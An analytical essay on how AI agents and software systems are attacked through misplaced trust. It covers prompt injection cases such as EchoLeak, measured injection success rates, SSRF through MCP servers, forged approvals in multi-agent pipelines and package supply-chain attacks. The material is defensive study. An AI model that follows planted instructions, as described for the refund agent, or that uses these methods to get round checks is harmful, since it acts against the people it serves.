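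Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. These measures made it harder for an attacker's text to reach the model and for data to get out, but the model still read instructions and content as one sequence. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the discoverers' own account, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other assistants may be vulnerable to it.

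Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate their case when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from a production system, and earlier attacks as largely theoretical. The theft was a demonstration, as far as anyone knows, and Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". In the earlier attacks he describes, the data leaves when the user clicks a link, while EchoLeak needs no click. Willison explains all of these attacks by arguing that a system becomes dangerous when it combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has the first two as soon as it can read tickets and look up customers.

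### The NCSC's argument

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote his post because he had noticed web security specialists treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to wait for an equivalent of the parameterized query. Because a model only predicts the next token, developers who train it to favour instructions, or who mark some text as data, are adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

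He suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks programmers can't repair it as they could Tymshare's compiler, so they should limit what a confused model can do. He recommends controls outside the model that restrict its actions, citing among others the work by Google and ETH Zurich on CaMeL, which tracks where values came from. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's ticket, the shop's agent could then ask for a refund, as the customer can, but not issue one. He says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

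The argument gives a good reason why nobody can guarantee that a current model will ignore an injected instruction. David C says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a complete fix. The argument shows less than its title might suggest, because it does not establish how often an injected instruction will succeed. A low enough success rate might be acceptable without a guarantee, so how much the missing guarantee matters depends partly on measuring that rate.

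### Rates in 2026

Testers plant attacks in the material an agent reads and count how often the model follows them. The results mean little without the number of attempts the attacker had. In July 2026 Anthropic published such figures in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. One test, built by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and model developers, used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The most resistant model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic was comparing its own products with its rivals', but it ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' services may have included some.

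Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also used attackers that refine their attempts, with 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios and 10 at each of 129 browser scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful try against models using extended thinking. Probes add a check on tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

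| Model | Coding, model alone | Coding, with probes | Browser, model alone | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 in coding and far worse in the browser, so a single rate for a model can mislead. The coding attacker had also trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it against these. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might break more than 13 scenarios.

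Later in the year, Gray Swan began publishing results itself in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. A shop that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose most of its protection without changing its own code.

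### Whether better training is enough

There is real evidence for the hopeful view. On the coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both with extended thinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimism on the browser test, where Opus 5 had no failures with auto mode on. The model alone failed in 11 scenarios. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic has been more cautious than the headline. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with the earlier Opus 4.5, called the problem "far from" solved but said the company was aiming for agents that could handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection.

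Attackers can try again, however. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 0.2% per attempt, 500 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate against earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

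The formula exaggerates the danger in one respect, because attempts aren't independent. With 0.56% of attempts succeeding, it predicts that 200 tries would break about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios. The attacker broke only 13, because the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker may therefore get nowhere by repeatedly attacking one well-defended agent, but will sooner or later find a weak one by attacking many. Anthropic points out that a single public web page can affect every agent that reads it. It also says that real attackers usually know less about their target than its testers did, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The point about detection would hold for a shop that monitors its tickets, but it applies less to a web page that thousands of unconnected agents visit once.

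Attacks improve along with the models. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment in February 2026. By July, Anthropic's coding attacker was succeeding in more than half of its scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. The tests may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the model had got worse, but the February result was a poor guide to July's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can overcome most defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Training on more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

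Better training clearly helps, and a shop has good reason to choose a resistant model. Whether it can rely on the model alone depends on how much one successful injection could cost. If the agent held only a capability for the one €40 refund, an occasional successful injection would be a small business expense, like refunds on false claims. An agent that can refund any order for any amount could lose the shop far more, and an attacker who fails with 499 tickets can send a 500th. Logs of failed tool calls, which David C recommends keeping, might expose the attacker before he succeeds, if someone at the shop reads them.

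## Requests trusted because they come from inside

Many systems accept a request without further checks if it comes from a known computer, the same machine, or the company's network. Their designers assumed that outsiders could not send requests from those places. But an outsider may still be able to get a person or program inside to send one for him.

### Trusted hosts and the Morris worm

In the 1980s, Berkeley's version of Unix let people move between computers without typing a password each time. An administrator could list other machines in a file called `hosts.equiv`, and the computer then let a user of any listed machine into the account with the same name. Users could write similar lists for their own accounts in a file called `.rhosts`. The computer identified the calling machine by its network address and accepted whatever user name that machine supplied. It also required the call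 to come from a low-numbered port, which on Unix only the administrator's programs could use. This requirement gave some assurance while professional administrators ran every computer on the network, but very little once people administered their own machines.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It entered some machines through flaws in their mail and user-information programs, and others through the trust lists. On each machine it reached, it guessed users' passwords. With a correct guess, it could run programs as that user, and it then sent other machines a request to run a command under the same username. A machine that trusted the first one ran the command without requiring a password. One weak password could therefore let the worm into a second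 machine where the same person had chosen a strong one. The worm also read the lists to find new targets, since two machines often trusted each other. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines was little more than a guess, and nobody knows how many the worm entered through the trust lists.

The worm's requests really did come from trusted machines, so it didn't need to forge an address. But in 1985 Morris had described how an attacker elsewhere could forge a trusted machine's address and imitate it by predicting the numbers that computers use to keep track of a connection. Administrators eventually replaced these services with SSH, which normally requires a caller to present a password or prove possession of a secret key.

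### Capital One and the metadata service

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send a request that he could not send himself. The server is a confused deputy whose authority comes from its position on the network.

A computer rented from AWS can look up facts about itself from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from that computer. The service also supplies temporary credentials for the computer's role, so programmers don't have to store permanent passwords on the machine. In the first version, a program obtained the credentials with a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page. The service did not require a password, because only programs on the machine were supposed to be able to reach it.

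In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, used this against the American bank Capital One. The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website, on a rented machine. Because of a configuration mistake, outsiders could make the firewall pass requests on to addresses they chose. The attack had four steps:

1. Thompson sent the firewall a request addressed to the metadata service.
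2. The firewall passed it on. The metadata service received it from the right machine and returned the credentials for the firewall's role.
3. The firewall sent the reply back to Thompson.
4. She used the credentials from outside to list the bank's storage and copy files from it.

The files held data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, mostly from credit card applications. Capital One learned of the theft in July from a stranger's emailed tip. AWS said the bank had misconfigured the firewall and had probably given the firewall's role broader permissions than intended. That criticism is fair, since there is no obvious reason for a firewall to read credit card applications. But the metadata service also gave credentials to anyone who could get one ordinary request relayed to it, and only AWS could change that.

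AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service in November 2019. A program must now get a session token by sending a PUT request, then include the token in a header, a labelled line at the top of a request, whenever it asks for metadata. Many SSRF flaws let an attacker choose a request's address but not its type or headers, so he can't complete either step. The service also rejects token requests that carry the header proxies commonly add when forwarding a request. By default, the packet containing the token expires after one network hop, so it can't get past a router.

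The second version still doesn't identify which program is making the request. Malicious code on the machine can get a token as easily as the firewall can, and an attacker who controls the type and headers of a relayed request can get one too.

For years AWS left the first version available unless a customer turned it off. In November 2023 it began enabling only the second version by default on machines launched through the quick-start option in its web console, and from mid-2024 it did the same for newly released machine types. Machines already running kept their settings.

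### Addresses supplied through MCP

An MCP client connecting to a server for the first time may not know where the user should log in. The server refuses the first request and replies with the address of a document. The document identifies a login service, which publishes further addresses, including the one for obtaining access tokens. The client fetches each address in turn.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, in the version accompanying the November 2025 specification, warns that a malicious server can supply addresses inside the client's network, such as those of a database, an administration page or the cloud metadata service. A client running on a company's server then requests them from behind the company's firewall. The reply goes to the client, but parts may reach the attacker in error messages or later requests. Some login steps use POST requests, which can change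 data, so an attacker may do damage without seeing any reply.

In *MCP Security Research*, felixbillieres reports that MCP's Python and TypeScript development kits fetched the first of these addresses without checking it, and that this affected Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests that somebody else had already reported the behaviour but doesn't confirm how much harm it could do.

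Servers can also be at risk when their tools fetch addresses that a model supplies. *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a tool that checked only whether the text looked like a web address, so it accepted the address of the metadata service. According to whyaiman's newsletter *MCP Security*, a flaw in Microsoft's MarkItDown server could expose credentials on AWS machines still using the first version of that service. The second version would refuse a plain GET request, but an internal database or administration page may not have that protection.

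Attackers can get around a block on a few known addresses. They can write an internal address in unusual notations that home-made checks miss, or use a permitted address that redirects the software to a forbidden one. In DNS rebinding, the attacker points his own domain name to a harmless address when the software checks it, then to an internal one when the software connects. The software therefore has to check the numerical address when it connects, and again after every redirect. A company can also send outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires clients running on servers to consider SSRF but only recommends particular measures.

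### Web pages that reach a developer's machine

Developers use Anthropic's MCP Inspector to test and debug servers. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains, the tool had no login because its makers intended it only for secure networks. Anyone who could connect to it could therefore use its feature for running commands on the machine.

Every web page a developer opens can run code in her browser, and requests from her browser to her laptop come from inside the laptop. Browsers already blocked pages from calling the usual addresses for the local machine, but on Mac and Linux computers a page could still reach it through 0.0.0.0. A malicious page could look for a running copy of Inspector and make it run commands. Version 0.14.1 of Inspector requires a session token, which the page does not have, and checks which website a request came from.

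Similar flaws have appeared since. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42559 rmcp* (2026) records that DNS rebinding gave outsiders access to servers built with rmcp, an official MCP library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81091* (2026) describes a different inspector, from the mcp-use project, that forwarded requests to any address the caller named, including private ones, and returned the replies. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, now lets administrators restrict which hosts and websites may use it, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11624*, the server merely prints a warning at startup if an administrator leaves either setting open to everyone.

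A server that was safe on one machine can also end up on the internet with its old settings. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports a scan that found 1,862 MCP servers requiring no authentication. Outsiders who find such a server have the same access as the agent it serves. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* describes a server that required a session identifier but checked only its format, so callers could make one up. Researchers at the security company Pillar showed that an attacker could combine this with an SSRF flaw to read from the internal network. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, fixed the SSRF flaw and added a token check, but left it optional.

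### Mohiuddin's disclosures

In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem. He predicted that, if so, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Mohiuddin's October update. By then Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed such a flaw after he reported it. He says his findings on five US federal government servers, including one that handles Veterans Affairs claims, remain unresolved.

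*CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, describes a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox. The Toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker, or a model following a planted instruction, could supply a path that sent the Toolbox to an internal address. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and NVD had not made its own assessment. The fix added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

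JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Mohiuddin says the finding was of medium severity and that the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted its Google module to Google's own hosts. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the security company Rapid7 also fixed a flaw in September, rated only 2.7.

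The JPMorgan case is good evidence for Mohiuddin's prediction. The bank had adapted its server from an AWS project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so it did not inherit the mistake. But the five fixes don't show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin chose where to look and Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers he examined. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* covers a broader sample. It describes an automated review of about 300 official MCP servers and reports vulnerabilities in three. Those were different flaws, including missing authentication, so the result doesn't show how common SSRF is either.

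### Agents that trust other agents

Mohiuddin calls the larger pattern "protocol pivoting." *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for an internet standards body, describes how it could work. An agent reads material containing a hidden instruction, which leads it to call an internal tool. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

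The draft attributes such attacks partly to MCP servers treating the arguments they receive as coming from an authorized host that has vetted them. A planted instruction can shape the arguments even when the host and its connection are genuine. MCP's rules on tools and login contain several binding security requirements, so the draft overstates its case in claiming that the protocol has none.

Agents may also rely on poor evidence when choosing other agents to work with. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different vendors work together. The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025) reports that Trustwave SpiderLabs found a rogue agent could get every request sent to it by making false claims about its capabilities.

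Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection, iXBT reports. He has a point, because the attack begins when a model follows a planted instruction. The objection applies less well to the flaws that have been repaired. An attacker who could call Google's Toolbox directly did not need prompt injection, and Google fixed that flaw by checking addresses.

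Delegation can make prompt injection harder to recognize, because the injected instruction reaches the second agent looking like a task from a fellow agent, and nothing may show that it started in an outsider's document. The published flaws don't demonstrate this step because they are in single servers, and Syed's draft leaves movement between protocols for further analysis.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a chain of agents more directly. A fixed program called the Supervisor sends each task through three stages. The Researcher retrieves information, the Validator approves or refuses the task, and the Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. One language model plays both the Researcher and the Validator. The team wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each attack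 three times.

The authors tested two attacks, each with and without an authorization check in front of the Executor. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, a routine that always forges an approval replaces the Validator. In the second, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims someone has already approved the task. The authorization check required a signed token, valid once and for one task, and also looked up whether a separate policy allowed the action.

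| Attack | Authorization check | Validator's review bypassed | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The Executor carried out every unsafe task when it relied on the Validator, and none when it had to pass the authorization check. The experimenters had replaced the Validator with their own routine, so the 100% bypass rate doesn't show that models are easy to fool.

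The false approval caused no unsafe actions, even without the authorization check. It was so conspicuous that the Validator treated it as suspicious and refused 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model call that removed such claims beforehand cut these refusals to 7.4%. With those claims removed, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the authorization check stopped them. Safin and colleagues expect that more plausible forgeries could mislead the Validator more often.

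They also tested the token and the policy separately against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but the token alone stopped nothing because the attacker could sign his own approvals. The token should be much harder to defeat without the key, but they did not test this. Their main policy copied the labels they used for scoring. A handwritten list of permitted actions, made without the labels, also stopped every unsafe task, though the same group wrote both the list and the labels.

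### Zero trust and its limit

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the general alternative to trusting requests because of where they come from. Being on the company's network or using one of its computers is not enough to get access to anything. When someone asks to use a resource, a policy engine checks who they are, which device they are using and what condition the device is in. An enforcement point in front of the resource then admits or refuses them. Permission applies only to that resource and lasts only for that session.

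MCP's recent changes make such checks more important. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision leaves endpoints and developers to enforce what the protocol used to enforce, and that network monitoring tools can't detect the new weak points. Separating systems is still worthwhile. In SD Times' *JFrog finds MCP-related vulnerability, highlighting need for stronger focus on security*, Gaetan Ferry of the security company GitGuardian recommends using separate MCP installations for sensitive and untrusted data.

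Zero trust checks the caller, but a caller may be passing on somebody else's request. Suppose the shop splits its agent in two, so that one reads tickets and asks the other, which controls payments, to issue refunds. The payments agent checks the reading agent's credentials every time. If ticket 4127 causes the reading agent to request a refund on someone else's order, the request still passes the check, because the credentials are genuine and the reading agent is allowed to request refunds. Infobae notes that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its developers designed it to do. NIST's document acknowledges a similar risk, that an attacker could induce a software agent to do something the attacker has no right to do.

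The policy in Safin and colleagues' experiment would not catch this either. It checked only the action and the data the action would touch, and the test included only unsafe tasks that the policy prohibited. It could stop a forbidden deletion, but not a permitted refund requested by the wrong person. To refuse that refund, the payments agent would need information showing that the request came from the customer's ticket. Otherwise, the reading agent's authority would have to be limited to its current task, so that while handling ticket 4127 it could request a refund only on order 88213.

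## Packages trusted because they are installed

A check on requests is only as good as the program that performs it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could put a back door in the login program even though the login program's source code contained nothing wrong. He made two changes to the C compiler's source. The first made the compiler add the back door whenever it compiled the login program, and the second made it add both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the resulting compiler and deleted the changes from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but the installed compiler still added the back door to the login program and both changes to any new copy of itself.

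Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than inspecting it. Hardly anyone today could use only code they wrote themselves. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation set out a partial answer. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the output should match it bit for bit. The test needs a second compiler that the attacker hasn't compromised and a build that gives the same output every time. Reading source code can therefore provide some evidence about a program if somebody also rebuilds the program and compares the results, but most people who install a package neither read its source nor rebuild it.

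### What an installation grants

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can use. Developers publish packages in registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone can open an account. Birsan (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, remarks on how much trust people put in the short command that installs a package. The command also fetches the package's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, so a developer who chooses one package may receive fifty.

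Like the package behind the shop's MCP server, all this code runs with the permissions of the account that starts it. On a developer's laptop, those permissions usually include access to her saved passwords, her cloud credentials and the keys she uses to publish her own packages. Some of the code runs before she uses the package, because npm lets a package include a script that runs after installation, and Python has a type of file that runs whenever Python starts.

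Package systems also determine which source a name refers to, who may publish the next version and whether a project updates to that version automatically. The developer may never have thought about these things.

### Which source a name refers to

Many companies keep private packages on their own servers and use them alongside public ones. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts how Alex Birsan, a security researcher, read a public PayPal file listing a project's dependencies and noticed names that did not exist on npm because they belonged to PayPal's private packages. He wondered which package an installer would choose if someone published a public package with the same name as a private one.

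When a package name existed in both a private and a public registry, the installer often installed the public package. Willison (2021) points to a common setting in pip, Python's installer, that makes it check both registries and take the highest version number. An attacker only had to learn the name of an internal package and publish a public one with the same name and a very high version number. The researcher Alex Birsan did this with test packages, and his code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. He earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

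A company could fix this in pip by naming its own server as the only source instead of an additional one. The two settings differ by one word in a command, and the insecure one causes no trouble until an attacker learns the name of an internal package. Language models have added a related risk because they sometimes invent plausible package names when they write code. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package, which developers call slopsquatting.

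### Who may publish the next version

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan the right to publish releases. Users who had decided to trust Collin now trusted Jia Tan as well, and most never heard of the change.

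Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the xz library, from late February and 9 March 2024, contained a back door. The SSH login server on some Linux systems loads xz indirectly, and the back door would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those systems. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains. The part that activated it was only in the release archives that distributors downloaded, so a reader of the repository would have missed it.

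The programmer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. Over several weeks, he traced this to xz and found that the back door was in the project itself, rather than one distributor's copy (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He thought the committer was probably involved rather than hacked, since the same person had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. In a reply, Delalande (2024) hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving that person would get extra scrutiny.

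### Whether a project takes new versions automatically

When a developer adds a package to a JavaScript project, npm normally records a range of acceptable versions instead of a single one. This lets bug fixes arrive without any work, but it also lets whoever publishes the next version put code on machines whose owners made no new decision to install it.

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages in September 2025. After an infected package was installed, it ran a script that searched the developer's machine for credentials and published what it found in a new public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site that owns npm. If the script found npm credentials, it used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. When other projects installed those versions, the script ran on more machines.

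Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 16 September that at least 187 packages were infected, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. GitHub says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it learned of the worm on 14 September and removed more than 500 packages. These figures count packages, and nobody has published a reliable count of the machines that installed them.

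### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through one interface, so a machine that runs it tends to hold a key for each provider. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads of the package a month. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a badly configured build workflow at Trivy, then used it to insert malicious code into 76 of the 77 labelled versions of a Trivy component that other projects run in their own builds. LiteLLM's build used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account, written by LiteLLM's two founders, lists three causes: the build did not pin Trivy to a specific version, the scanner ran in the same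 environment as the release process, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing. The attacker used those credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs each time it starts, so having the package installed was enough for the code to run. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to the attacker.

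FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in an AI research product, found the attack because of a mistake in the malware. One of its engineers had an MCP server set up in the code editor Cursor. FutureSearch (2026) reports that six minutes after version 1.82.8 was uploaded, Cursor ran a command that fetched this server and its dependencies, including LiteLLM, which the engineer had not asked for. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again. This repeated until the laptop froze, and without the freeze the engineer might not have investigated.

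Accounts of the attack's reach differ widely. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a similar window of about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures seem more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than the quarantine in FutureSearch's timeline. FutureSearch may have counted only part of the period. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, since one build server can fetch the same package hundreds of times a day.

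### postmark-mcp

LiteLLM's attacker had to break in, but the publisher of postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI agents send email through the company Postmark, was allowed to publish it. He copied the code from Postmark's repository and used the company's name. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its MCP server on npm before, so anyone could take the name.

The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 contained one new line, which added the publisher's address as a hidden recipient of every email. Koi counted 15 harmless versions before that one. Snyk (2025) found that the first version appeared on 15 September 2025 and the last on 17 September, so the harmless period lasted about two days. These dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work.

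Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, also guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and sending the publisher between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads came from active users, each an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those were of harmless versions, and some were probably by automated scanners, so the true number of victims could be much lower. Postmark confirmed Koi's finding about the added line, which doesn't depend on the guess.

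The theft didn't require a stolen password, because the package's job was to send email. Having the agent's user confirm each message wouldn't have helped either. The model produced a call with the right recipient, and the harness could show the user that call, but the server added the other address afterwards.

### Skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Installing one can therefore let a stranger put code on the machine and text in the model's context. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill is not isolated from the agent's permissions, so it can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

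In early 2026 Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them malicious, or about 12%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used fake prerequisites. Each skill looked useful, but its instructions called for installing other software first, and that software stole data from Macs. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender of about 17%, based on skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Neither figure measures how often people installed the malicious skills. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the 335 seem to come from a single campaign, so the high percentage may be due more to one busy attacker than to widespread abuse.

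### What the repairs would have stopped

Developers can pin the versions they use, delay updates, require signed records of how a package was built, or isolate the code they install. Nobody has rerun these attacks against each defence, so the table gives judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | Fixed versions with hashes | Three-day delay | Signed build records | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
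| Dependency confusion | Yes | Only if someone spots the fake | Yes, if the installer expects a particular publisher | Limits the damage |
| xz Utils | Until the next upgrade | No | Makes it harder | Very little |
| Shai-Hulud | Until the next upgrade | Probably, in most cases | Yes, if the installer requires them | Yes, if no publishing keys are within reach |
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the installer requires them | Protects everything except LiteLLM's own keys |
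| postmark-mcp | Only for those who already had a harmless version | No | No | No |

Fixing a package's version is called pinning. A good lock file lists the exact version of every package in a project along with its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image used pinned packages and escaped the attack. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version, and FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. A lock file protects the project that has it, but not people who install that project as a library, because their installers choose versions again.

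What the developer pins to also matters. A project pinned to one of Trivy's version labels could still have received the malicious code, because the attackers moved the labels. PyPI recommends pinning to the identifier that the version-control system computes from the code itself, which nobody can move. But a hash only guarantees that the file is the one the developer chose, so someone who pinned xz 5.6.1 would still have received the back door.

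A delay, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version less than a few days old. This would have been ample to avoid the LiteLLM attack. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose malicious version came out on 17 September and was gone only by the 25th, or xz, whose back door went unnoticed for about a month. Some Linux distributions avoided the xz back door because they took longer than that to adopt new versions. Most of the affected distributions were very new or continuously updated, according to Linux Compatible. A delay also holds back security fixes, so some update tools skip it for those.

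Delaying installation of new packages works as long as someone examines them during the delay, which people can do without depending on them. PyPI has researchers who scan new uploads, and when malware from the same campaign as the LiteLLM attack appeared in the package telnyx, reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine, though that still took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Without such checks, a delay might only postpone discovery. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack because it installed the package within minutes of its release and a laptop froze. If everyone had waited three days, the malware might have been three days old before anyone noticed it. Examining packages is also harder when the malware is designed to avoid notice, as the code in xz was.

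An ordinary signature proves only that the holder of a key approved a file, and in the xz case, as Liguori (2024) pointed out on the mailing list, the attacker had the key. A signed build record, which PyPI calls an attestation, also links a package to the source code and build system that produced it. LiteLLM's attacker uploaded packages that matched nothing in the project's repository, so an installer that required such a record would have refused them. For xz, the attacker would have had to put the activating code in the repository too, where somebody might have seen it, though nobody had suspected the malicious test files already there. The record would not have exposed the extra line in postmark-mcp, because the publisher could have built the package honestly from his own malicious source. The login program built by Thompson's compiler would also pass, because the compiler did build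 it from clean source code.

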